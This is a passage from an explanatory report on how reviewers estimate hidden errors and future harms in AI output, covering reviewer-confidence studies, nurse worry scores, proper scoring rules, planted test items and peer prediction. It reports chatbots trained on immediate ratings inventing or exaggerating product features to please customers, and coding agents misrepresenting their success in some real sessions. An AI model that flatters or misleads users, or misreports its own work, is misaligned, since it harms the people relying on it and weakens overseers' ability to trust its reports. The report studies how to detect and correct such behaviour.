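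Some participants had doubts that they didn't follow up. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Two others raised concerns about the agent's process but decided not to check. The researchers have a record of these doubts only because they had asked participants to think aloud.

The second study asked participants whether a result was correct and let them answer yes, no or "insufficient information to confirm". During the study, the researchers realized that the third answer was valid for several of the results, which supports offering reviewers a "cannot tell" option. People who wrongly accepted a result often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Participants judged 39% of the wrong results correctly when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's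 assumptions, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the displays.

The third study tested a new interface built around such a list. It used yes-or-no answers, followed by a confidence rating from 1 to 7. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary one, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful difference. The confidence ratings changed more:

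| Participant's decision | Average confidence, ordinary interface | Average confidence, new interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct result | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong result | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong result | 3.54 | 4.23 |

People using the ordinary interface were less confident about the wrong results they accepted than about the correct ones, so a manager could have used their confidence to choose what to recheck. That difference disappeared with the new interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed, since some of those marks were wrong.

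The numbers work out to only 11 wrongly accepted results under each interface, so this could be partly chance. Still, a company that redesigns its review screen should check whether the new screen makes reviewers' estimates less informative, even if their verdicts stay just as accurate.

Experts also miss many errors in their own field. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages seeded with errors. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The detection rates don't show whether the doctors suspected they had missed any.

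### Does expecting errors lead to more checking?

An estimate could also be useful before a review, by helping the reviewer decide how carefully to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a mathematical model of this decision. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q, finding an error takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of still not having found it falls exponentially with time. Fixing an error that the reviewer finds costs R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. The checking time that minimizes the expected total cost is then

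V = κ × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − R)

If q is below q₀, checking isn't worth the time. Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so q₀ is about 0.85%. If 30% of drafts contain an error, a reviewer who knows this should spend about 18 minutes on each and would let an error through in 0.85% of them. A reviewer who believes the error rate is 3% would stop after about 6 minutes and let an error through in 8.5% of the same drafts, ten times as many.

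Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers, all copies of one Claude model. They checked short financial briefs containing nine figures and could look up the source of each one. Their instructions put a lookup at 3 minutes and a missed error at 10 hours of lost time. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

When Lijo told the reviewers the true error rate, they checked more as it rose, but almost always all or nothing. At 2%, three in four checked nothing, and from 10% upwards they all checked everything. Lijo then gave them briefs of which 30% contained an error:

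| What the reviewer was told | Reviews with no lookups | Briefs that went out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% error rate (true) | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| 3% error rate (false) | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |

The whole difference came from reviewers checking less. Reviewers corrected the wrong figure whenever they looked up a line that exposed it. So a mistaken belief about the error rate made reviewers worse at deciding whether to look, but not at judging what they saw.

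In a further test, Lijo told the reviewers to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI wrote that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing. A doubt recorded on a review form can also lead to no checking, so a company could tie an action to the estimate, such as requiring someone to read the refund files whenever it exceeds 20%.

These reviewers weren't people, and their instructions stated the costs. A person doesn't usually calculate the break-even point before opening a file, and might keep checking out of habit or stop out of boredom. The closest human evidence Lijo discusses is an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 38 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26 minutes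 and were right 60% of the time. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much or just had little at stake. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't give some consultants a different error rate for GPT-4 than others.

If people respond as the AI reviewers did, low estimates could reinforce themselves. A reviewer who expects faults in 3% of an agent's changes would check few of them and find few faults, and the record would seem to confirm the 3%. A company could guard against this by fully checking some changes regardless of the estimate. By Lijo's formula, reviewers would need to fully check about 67 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 4.5%.

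## Can reviewers foresee harm that has not happened yet?

To estimate the chance that the checkout change will overcharge someone once the shop adds a second currency, the reviewer has to predict what the shop, its engineers and its customers will do. Replication forecasts show that people can sometimes predict results nobody has seen. But those forecasters weren't judging the work of a system that had been rewarded in training for impressing them.

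### Advice that shapes its own rating

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published at ACL 2026) raises a serious objection to using people's predictions in training. The value of advice depends on what happens after someone acts on it, but people usually rate it before then, so their rating depends on a prediction that the advice itself influences. A chatbot can get a high rating by making customers expect a good outcome, which may be easier than helping them get one. A model trained on these ratings then invents or exaggerates good points and leaves out bad ones.

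This resembles deceptive inflation, except that the reviewer's mistake is about the future and not about something the AI has already done.

Liang and colleagues express the problem with two values. Let s be the state of the world after a conversation, such as which televisions in a shop have 8K screens. Let z be the customer's state of mind at that point, and U(s, z) the average value of what follows when a customer in that state of mind acts in that world. The foresight value is

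sum over s of b(s | z) × U(s, z)

where b(s | z) is the probability the customer gives to each state of the world. The hindsight value is

sum over s of P(s | w) × U(s, z)

where P(s | w) comes from a world model, an AI model that simulates outcomes, using information w that leaves out the conversation. The chatbot's words can change z. In the first formula, z affects both what the customer does and how well they expect it to turn out. In the second, it affects only what they do.

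In the paper's scoring rule, buying the cheapest product with a required feature is worth 1, and buying a more expensive one with the feature is worth somewhat less. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product without the feature is worth −1. Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the cheapest set in the shop is only 4K. The chatbot claims that it is 8K, and the customer is 95% convinced and buys it. The foresight value is

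0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9

A world model that hasn't seen the conversation might give the set a 10% chance of being 8K, making the hindsight value 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. A more convincing lie could push the value estimated from the conversation towards 1, but the hindsight value would stay at −0.8.

So the world model doesn't have to be accurate to remove the reward for distorting the customer's expectations, but its accuracy still matters. If it gave the 4K set a 90% chance of being 8K, the hindsight value would be 0.8, and training would reward the chatbot for selling that set. Nothing the chatbot told the customer could make the error larger, but the customer would still buy the wrong television.

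### Simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested this with shopping chatbots. Each simulated customer needed a product with one particular feature and had three products to choose from. Only the chatbot could see a table of the products' features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided what to buy, simulated the outcome and chose which of two shops had given better service. In ordinary RLHF, it compared the shops before learning the outcome, whereas in hindsight training it first learned whether the purchase had the required feature.

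For one small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, the results were:

| When the simulated customer gave feedback | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own base model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

After ordinary RLHF, the simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. Since a purchase can't score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them bought a product without the feature they needed. Hindsight training produced a positive average even with the weaker world model, which fits the argument that the simulation need not be perfect, though that average was 0.18, still far from 1.

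The same pattern appeared with restaurant recommendations and course advice. But in these tasks the outcome depends mainly on a fact already in a table. Simulating whether a television has an 8K screen is much easier than simulating what a change to a payment system will do over two years.

Hindsight can also leave out what would have happened otherwise. In one failure that Liang and colleagues describe, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it and found that the racks were adjustable, so nothing in the outcome showed that they had overpaid by $180.

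### What 200 people thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online. Each had to find a product with a given feature, using prepared replies from one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, a slightly newer chatbot. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether anything they had bought had that feature, and rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep the product or return it.

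| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at the first row would think the two chatbots were equally good. With the hindsight-trained chatbot, people who gave higher initial ratings also tended to get better outcomes. With the other, the researchers found no significant correlation between initial ratings and outcomes, so the ratings gave little indication of who had made a bad purchase.

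This is good evidence that immediate ratings can hide a bad outcome, but the setting was simple. Participants typically finished in about five minutes, spent no money of their own and learned one clear fact at the end. All the feedback used in training came from simulated customers rather than people. The researchers checked this substitution in ten scenarios with 30 people each. The large model's shop preference matched the human majority's every time, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. These scenarios can't show whether the model would also match experts judging complicated work.

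### Keeping the prediction out of the reward

A company can answer this objection by storing a reviewer's prediction separately, instead of rewarding the AI for it, and comparing it with the outcome later. Suppose 100 customers of one chatbot estimate, on average, a 90% chance that their purchase has the right feature, but only 40 purchases do. Another chatbot's 100 customers also estimate 90%, and 88 purchases do. The estimates are the same at first, but the later gap of 50 points shows that the first chatbot was misleading. Belief-aware learning could also use the distorted prediction, by treating the high rating as approval of the 8K television the customer expected.

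*RLHS* tested neither idea. Participants rated their satisfaction and never stated a probability, so the study can't show how much a separate field would have reduced the problem. The field also wouldn't have protected the customers at the time. A reviewer misled by the output will enter a low chance of harm, so a manager who rechecks only the changes with high estimates will skip it.

Keeping reviewers' predictions from acting as a reward is also hard, even if the training algorithm never uses them. If a company trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one whose reviewers predict the least harm, it is selecting partly for the model's ability to reassure reviewers.

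### Nurses who record their worry

Hospitals provide better evidence on whether recorded unease can predict harm. Many use early warning scores, which add up points for abnormal vital signs such as a fast pulse. Nurses may sense that a patient is getting worse before the score rises, and the outcome is often known within a day. Unlike the patient, the chatbot has been through training that rewards appearing sound to its reviewer.

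Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, had nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and whenever it changed. The nurses recorded the scores on a separate form outside the medical record. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, they flagged 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers who didn't know the worry scores examined each case, and a majority confirmed 77% of them.

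The normal risk of a transfer to intensive care was 0.15% per patient-day. It rose to 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4, and to 5.8% after a 4. Discrimination was excellent (at least 0.92), but even the highest score usually wasn't followed by a transfer. The reviewers looked only at cases nurses had flagged, so the 77% doesn't show how many deteriorations the nurses missed.

Nurses using the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score record whether they are worried and also check nine possible grounds for worry, including changes in breathing, agitation, and a patient saying they don't feel well. *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) reports a year of its use on three surgical wards. Nurses recorded worry in 605 of the 18,727 measurements where vital signs were normal. They called a doctor in 62 of those cases, and more than half of the calls led to a necessary intervention. These figures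 don't show how many of the other 543 worries were justified.

Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues (2024), in *Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale*, tested a similar nine-item scale with 313 patients in Belgium. Within 24 hours, ten of them died, needed an urgent resuscitation call or went to intensive care unexpectedly. The nurses' scale had flagged nine of the ten, and the vital-sign score had flagged three. But 22 of the 31 patients flagged by the nurses' scale had none of these outcomes, and ten events are too few for a reliable comparison.

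### What worry adds to measured signs

A worried nurse may simply have noticed the same fast pulse as the warning score. To find out whether worry adds anything, researchers have to compare predictions from the measured signs with predictions from both together. Three comparisons give different answers:

| Record of the nurse's concern | Discrimination of measured signs alone | Concern alone | Both |
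|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Dutch indicators, surgical wards | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| How often nurses made entries, US intensive care | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| "Stable/expected" or "managing instability", US wards | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The first row covers 3,522 patients at one hospital. The nurses' plain statement that they were worried scored 0.81, slightly below the nine indicators, so asking for specific grounds may have helped. The combined score did better than either source alone, as we would expect if nurses notice things that the vital signs don't reflect.

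The second row comes from *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026), which used records from 208 hospitals. The combined model's alarms were right 26% of the time, compared with 12% for vital signs alone and 19% for nurses' entries alone. Some of the gain over vital signs may come from the method, because the vital-sign score used fixed points while the combined model learned its weights from the data.

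In the third row, *Data vs. Intuition*, a study of 14,265 patients by Edelson, Carey and colleagues, found that nurses' judgments added no predictive value to either of two warning scores (the table shows the better one). Patients labeled "managing instability" deteriorated more often, 12.1% against 7.0%, but the label was a poor predictor. The form offered only two answers, and nurses filled it in after a computer had rated the patient as high risk. Both features probably made the nurses' judgments less useful. A reviewer who must choose between "fine" and "concerned" after an AI monitor has raised an alarm may add just as little.

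### The CONCERN trial

CONCERN, a warning system developed in the US, infers how worried nurses are from what they do in the electronic record, without asking them. Hospital rules set how often a nurse must check each patient. A nurse who takes an extra blood pressure reading at an unusual hour, adds a comment to a reading or withholds a scheduled drug has probably noticed something worrying.

*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) reports that the CONCERN model mostly counts such entries and ignores the values in them. The model also searches nurses' notes for 21 kinds of content. One of these, "general concern", is the closest it comes to using stated worry. In the paper's tests, a high CONCERN score 48 hours before an event was about as informative as a high vital-sign score 6 hours before. The claim that CONCERN gives 42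 hours' more warning comes from this comparison.

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 hospital units, covering 60,893 hospital stays, either to show staff the CONCERN score or to carry on as usual. On units that showed the score, the risk of death was 35.6% lower after adjustment, the average stay was 158 hours instead of 173, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more likely. Patients sometimes moved between the two kinds of unit, and the researchers had to allow for this in the analysis.

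The trial is strong evidence that sharing signs of concern can prevent harm. It is only indirect evidence for a form field where people state their concern, since it didn't compare CONCERN with a worry form. For AI review, it suggests also recording reviewers' behavior, such as which files they reopened or where they ran an extra test. This would take them no extra effort and might be harder to fake than a percentage. It would also be a kind of surveillance, and reviewers who knew about it might change how they worked.

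As the extra transfers suggest, all these studies are hard to interpret because people act on warnings. At the Mayo Clinic, nurses contacted a doctor or other clinician in 97% of cases where their worry rose to 3, and some of those calls presumably led to the transfers that the worry then "predicted". In a study of deaths, by contrast, a warning looks like a false alarm if it leads to treatment and the patient survives. The CONCERN trial could measure the benefit because the units that saw the score were randomly chosen. A software company that fixes every change with a high estimate would have no such comparison, and its most useful reviewers could appear the most pessimistic.

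### Rare, slow and diffuse harms

Romero-Brufau and colleagues suggest that nurses can recognize deterioration because they watch patients closely and get rapid, consistent feedback. Consistent with this, nurses with less than a year's experience were right less often when they raised an alarm (68% against 79%). The study confirmed about one deterioration per 82 patient-shifts, so a nurse with five patients would see one roughly every 16 shifts. The nurse would usually learn within a day whether the worry was justified.

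AI reviewers would get far less feedback on rare harms. Suppose a reviewer approves 2,500 changes a year and one in 10,000 causes a serious payment failure. The reviewer has a 78% chance of seeing no failures in a year. If the true rate were twice as high, the chance would still be 61%. A year without failures is therefore weak evidence about which rate is right, and even weaker evidence about whether the reviewer can tell a dangerous change from a safe one.

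With slow harms, the outcome may arrive after it can teach anyone anything. If the shop adds a second currency two years from now, the reviewer may have left, and the company will probably have replaced the coding agent. Liang and colleagues give a formula that shows how much a short observation period can miss. If an evaluator sees the consequences up to step N, the comparison between two ways of behaving can be wrong by at most

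γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in one step, and γ is again the weight of each step relative to the one before. Suppose each step is a day and γ is 0.999, so that a harm a year away counts about 69% as much as one today. After 90 days, the possible error is still 91% of what it would be if the evaluator had seen nothing at all. After five years it is 16%. These are worst cases, and for a television with the wrong screen the first day is enough. But the 90-day question about the checkout change could miss most of what matters if the damage builds up slowly.

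Diffuse harms may never produce an outcome that anyone can trace to one output. A thousand small changes can each make the shop's code slightly harder to maintain, yet an engineer asked about any one of them could truthfully say it caused no harm. Or suppose a chatbot's flattering advice raises the share of users who make a costly mistake from 2% to 2.1%. A company would need more than 300,000 users in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Even if it detected the difference, it would not know which conversations had caused the harm.

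A reviewer can still describe how such a harm might come about, perhaps using a premortem, and name an early sign to watch for. For the second currency, the sign could be a test order that charges the wrong amount. Simulation could supply an outcome immediately, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated, multi-stage consequences will need more adaptive methods than theirs. Feedback would also be as scarce for the world model as for the reviewer, since nobody could check its two-year forecasts for two years.

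## How can an estimate be scored when the truth stays hidden?

An AI company may never learn whether a change contained a hidden error, whereas a hospital usually learns within a day whether a nurse's worry was justified. The company therefore can't easily tell a candid reviewer from one who writes whatever is convenient. Reviewers may have reasons to understate the risk they believe exists, such as avoiding extra work or a future lawsuit. The company can counter these incentives by scoring estimates against the truth. This requires finding out the truth for at least some changes and using a scoring method that doesn't favor dishonest estimates.

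### The Brier score

Weather forecasters met this problem long before AI reviewers did. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters could end up "playing the system", which meant forecasting whatever would score well instead of what they expected. The penalty he proposed is now called the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give its modern form for a yes-or-no event:

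(p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

Suppose a reviewer believes there is a 30% chance that a change contains a hidden error. If they write p, they can expect a penalty of

0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.3)²

The last term is zero only when p is 0.3, so every other answer costs more on average:

| Estimate written | Penalty if there is an error | Penalty if there is none | Expected penalty |
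|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

A scoring rule is strictly proper if the honest answer has a lower expected penalty than any other answer, whatever the person believes. Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the company used the plain distance between p and y, the same reviewer would expect a penalty of 0.42 for writing 30% and 0.30 for writing zero, so reviewers would learn to report any suspicion below 50% as zero. The payments in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had a similar flaw, because a student who was 60% sure of a program earned more by claiming certainty.

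(Brier's own figures are twice as large because he added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain". Forecasting 0.3 every day when it rains on 3 days in 10 scores 0.42 in his paper and 0.21 in the modern version.)

The incentive to write an honest estimate rather than a nearby one is fairly weak. If the company pays $10 minus $10 times the penalty, a reviewer who believes the chance is 30% can expect $7.90 for writing 30%, $7.80 for 20% and $7.00 for zero. If writing 30% means another hour of unpaid checking, few people will do it for an extra 90 cents. The incentive almost disappears for rare harms, because writing zero when you believe the chance is 1% adds only 0.0001 to the expected penalty. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is much harsher. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it is infinite for someone who wrote zero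 for an event that then occurs.

The usual theory also assumes that the reviewer holds one precise probability and maximizes their expected score, as *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) explains. These assumptions don't fit a reviewer whose honest answer is "somewhere between 10% and 40%", or one who fears a single embarrassing miss more than a poor average score.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number, so a reviewer who discriminates well can still score badly. Lower scores are better. Of the three imaginary reviewers who assessed 40 changes, Cleo scores 0.12, Ana scores 0.19 by writing 25% every time, and Ben comes last with 0.27, even though he gave all ten faulty changes higher estimates than any of the others. If the company had converted his 90% to 100% and his 60% to zero, he would have scored a perfect 0. Waghmare and Ziegel note that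 different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the company should choose a rule based on how it will use the estimates. A manager choosing what to recheck should calculate discrimination separately.

### Planted errors and known answers

The quickest way to score an estimate is to plant cases whose true answers are known in advance. Companies that buy human ratings often do this by mixing in "golden questions". Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these questions need clear answers and must look like the rest of the work.

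They tested this with 90 online annotators, who each saw nine pairs of AI answers and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two pairs were golden questions, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For half of the annotators, the golden questions looked like all the others. For the other half, these questions contained an instruction such as "select Response 2".

| Golden questions | Accuracy on other pairs, annotators who passed | Accuracy on other pairs, annotators who failed |
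|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an obvious instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Disguised questions separated careful annotators from careless ones somewhat better, although 45 people per group is a small sample for comparing the two gaps. The researchers also chose the other seven pairs because a reward model was confident about the answer. The experiment therefore shows that golden questions can detect inattention on easy items, but it gives little evidence of how well they would identify people who can sense a subtle fault.

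Golden questions are easy to score once they exist, but Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred of them because annotators can learn to recognize a small set.

For the second field, the equivalent of a golden question is a change with a seeded error. If the company scored only these changes, a reviewer could get a perfect score by writing 100% on every form. The company therefore also needs to score changes it knows to be sound, which take more work to prepare because someone has to check them thoroughly.

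Planting errors also makes errors more common. Suppose the company plants errors in 200 of 1,000 changes, and 10% of the other 800 have natural ones. Then 280 of the 1,000 contain errors, and a well-calibrated reviewer who can't tell planted errors from natural ones will put the chance of an error at 28% on average. Anyone using these estimates to decide on a release would think the agent's real work contained errors almost three times as often as it does. The company can correct for this because it knows how many errors it planted, but the reviewer can't.

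The hardest problem with planted faults is that they may be easier to find than real ones, as critics said of Mills's planted faults in the 1970s. If a reviewer suspected most planted faults but hardly any natural ones, the company would trust their low estimates too much. Planting faults is also risky when the product handles payments, because the company must remove every one before release. It could instead reuse old changes whose faults surfaced after release. Those faults are natural, but they are still the kind that somebody eventually noticed.

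### Fifty random checks

Thoroughly checking a random sample of real changes avoids relying on artificial errors. The sample has to be random because checking only the changes reviewers suspect would miss the errors nobody suspected.

Suppose reviewers assess 1,000 changes and give 100 of them an estimate of 20% or more. The company checks those 100 and finds faults in 40. If it stops there, it will have no idea how many of the other 900 are faulty. So it also picks 50 of the 900 at random and finds faults in 3. Each of these checks stands for 18 changes, which gives an estimate of

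3 × 18 = 54

unsuspected faults, more than the reviewers caught.

That estimate is still rough. Finding 3 faults in 50 changes is a rate of 6%, but the usual 95% range runs from about 2% to 16%, or about 20 to 145 faulty changes among the 900. Checking 200 changes and finding 12 faults would narrow the range to roughly 30 to 90. Discrimination is even harder to judge from the sample of 50, because the company has only three faulty changes whose estimates it can compare with the rest.

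Finding no cases in a few dozen random checks would not show that there are none. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, reports that coding agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of the 8,600 real sessions that the research group Transluce studied. At that rate, 50 random checks would find no cases about 36% of the time.

Random selection is also necessary for honest estimates. If only high estimates led to a check, a reviewer who always wrote zero would never be penalized, whatever the scoring rule.

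Even a thorough check can miss faults. Suppose the expert checker finds 60% of them. A reviewer who believes there is a 30% chance of a fault should then expect the expert to find one only 18% of the time, so reporting 18% earns the best expected score. A proper scoring rule encourages people to report their honest belief about whatever the company measures, which here is what the expert finds. If the expert tends to overlook omissions, a reviewer who is good at spotting them will lose points for mentioning them.

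The cost of expert checks depends on how clear the answers are. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who pays attention to a share η of comparisons and flips a coin on the rest. The chance that the annotator agrees with an expert is

(1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how strongly the two tend to favor the same answers. If most comparisons are close calls and c is 0.2, a fully attentive annotator agrees with the expert 60% of the time, and one who pays attention to only 80% of comparisons agrees 58% of the time. Telling them apart takes a lot of checks. On three real datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that it would take 100 to 500 per annotator even in the best case. An annotator might label 1,000 comparisons a week, and a company that could afford several hundred expert checks a week for each annotator could have the experts do the labeling.

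On a fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear, far fewer checks were enough. Faults in code should be closer to this case, because a demonstrated fault isn't a matter of taste.

Repeating some comparisons is cheaper, and Liu, Wang and colleagues find that it can also make the two annotators easier to tell apart. If attentive people contradict themselves 5% of the time, a fully attentive annotator would give the same answer in 95% of repeats, and one who was attentive to 80% of comparisons would do so in 86%. But consistency still indicates only how carefully annotators work, not how accurate they are.

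### Waiting for the outcome

There may be nothing yet to check estimates of downstream harms against, so the company has to wait for outcomes. Forecasting research already works this way. *AlphaBet* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train AI agents to forecast events, describes proper scores as a way to evaluate and train a forecaster from eventual outcomes, without anyone knowing the true probability.

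It also distinguishes two ways a forecast can fall short. An information gap is the difference between what the forecaster's material supports and what all the available material would support. A reporting gap is the difference between what the forecaster's material supports and what they report. A code reviewer who reads only three of nine files has an information gap. If those three files justify an estimate of 25% and the reviewer writes 5%, there is also a reporting gap. A poor score alone doesn't show which gap caused it, but the observation record helps because it lists what the reviewer had seen.

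Waiting for outcomes requires little checking, but the scores arrive late and some outcomes may go unrecorded. If customers report only half of the payment faults they encounter, a reviewer who believes there is a 30% chance of a fault will score best by writing 15%. Outcomes also mislead when a high estimate prompts someone to act, as with the nurses' warnings.

### Paying for careful work

A reviewer can be honest and still lazy. The Brier score does give some reward for finding out more. Suppose that reading the other six files would lead the reviewer to revise the 30% to 60% in four cases out of ten and to 10% in the other six. Their expected penalty would fall from 0.21 to

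0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.15

With the $10 payment, that improvement is worth 60 cents to the reviewer if the company always learns the truth, and 3 cents if it checks one change in 20. If the reading takes $5 worth of the reviewer's time, the company would have to put about $1,700 at stake on each checked change to make it worthwhile. It would be simpler for the company to pay by the hour and use the scores to decide who gets more work.

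How the company turns scores into pay also matters. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the average result. They measure how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it observed the quality of the work directly. In their model, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n with rising pay, where n is the number of checked items, and to 1/√(n log n) with a bonus. Going from 50 checks to 200 would therefore cut the shortfall to a quarter with rising pay, but only to a bit under half with a bonus. Bonuses do worse because annotators can reduce their effort to the point where they only just expect to pass. These are theoretical rates for large samples, so they are only a rough guide for a small team.

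### Comparing reviewers with each other

Some estimates will never be checked against a known answer. One example is the estimated chance that a chatbot's advice slightly worsened a user's decisions. Peer prediction methods score people using only what others report. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) review these methods in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* and are skeptical of them.

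The simplest version pays reviewers for agreeing with a randomly chosen colleague. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty, and careful reviewers independently become suspicious of 80% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. When one reviewer is suspicious, the chance of a fault is about 30%, and the chance that the colleague is also suspicious is about 31%. The suspicious reviewer is therefore more likely to match the colleague by writing "fine", so this scheme rewards reviewers for hiding their suspicions when faults are rare.

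Some later methods subtract the agreement that would occur by chance, which they estimate from reports on other changes. Careful reviewers are suspicious of 13.5% of all changes and satisfied with 86.5%:

| A suspicious reviewer writes | Chance of a match | Usual rate of that answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "suspect" | 0.31 | 0.135 | +0.17 |
| "fine" | 0.69 | 0.865 | −0.17 |

A reviewer now scores higher by answering honestly, as long as the colleague is honest too. Writing "fine" without reading no longer helps when everyone does it, because actual agreement and the expected agreement subtracted from it are both 100%, which gives a score of zero.

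But reviewers can still coordinate on something irrelevant. Suppose they all write "suspect" whenever the agent's summary is short, and half of the summaries are short. They always agree, but chance alone would make them agree half the time, so they score 0.5. Careful, honest reviewers average about 0.05 in this example, so the shortcut scores ten times as high without any reading. Gao and colleagues prove that when such easy cues exist, no method can guarantee that honesty pays everyone best if it scores people only on one another's reports, without advance knowledge of how those reports should be distributed. Reviewers could drift towards the same shortcut without conspiring, by noticing what earns money. In some experiments that Gao and colleagues cite, people reported truthfully, but in another they colluded on uninformative answers.

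### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An accurate prediction earns points, and an answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted. This second part of the score is roughly

log(actual share / predicted share)

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. In the example above, a suspicious reviewer expects 31% of colleagues to be suspicious, and an unsuspicious one expects 11%. If the change is faulty, about 80% of reviewers will be suspicious, but the average prediction will be only about 27%. The answer "suspect" is then more common than predicted and scores about +1.1. If the change is sound, about 10% will be suspicious and the average prediction will be 13%, so the same answer scores about −0.3.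 A suspicious reviewer doesn't know whether the change is faulty, but will score better on average by reporting the suspicion.

The method requires everyone to start with the same beliefs about how common faults are and how reviewers react to them, and to expect the others to be honest. Unlike the original form of peer prediction, it doesn't require the company to know those beliefs. But Gao and colleagues point out that its guarantee needs an unlimited number of participants, while a change to a checkout page may have only two reviewers. Later versions work with three or more people, but honesty still isn't the only stable outcome.

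There is some evidence that the Bayesian truth serum works for private knowledge. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports studies that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items were invented. People who claimed to recognize those items were heavily penalized in the scoring, and paying people by their scores made their answers more truthful. A related method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. According to MIT News, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on questions that included state capitals and dermatologists' diagnoses. The researchers could count the errors because those questions had known answers.

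Peer prediction has also shown promise for AI models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), training based on it made deceptive models more accurate, even when the scoring model had only 0.135 billion parameters, and outperformed training on the ratings of an AI judge about 50 times larger. The method also became more resistant to deception as the gap between the weak scorer and the strong models widened. These models were answering questions, and it is unknown whether the results carry over to people estimating faults.

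### A fault that everyone overlooks

All of these methods depend on someone noticing something. Suppose two changes look identical to every reviewer, but one has a fault in a file that nobody opened. The reviewers' honest reports and predictions are the same for both changes, so the scores, which are calculated only from those reports and predictions, are also the same. If all 100 reviewers write "fine" and correctly predict that the others will, they get the same score whether or not the fault exists.

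The seven omissions that every AI system missed in Litvak's test are a real example. If the systems had scored one another, missing the same omissions would have counted in their favor, or at least not against them. A reviewer who noticed a missing disclosure but expected nobody else to notice it would also have little reason to report it, because they would expect the report to lower their chance of agreement.

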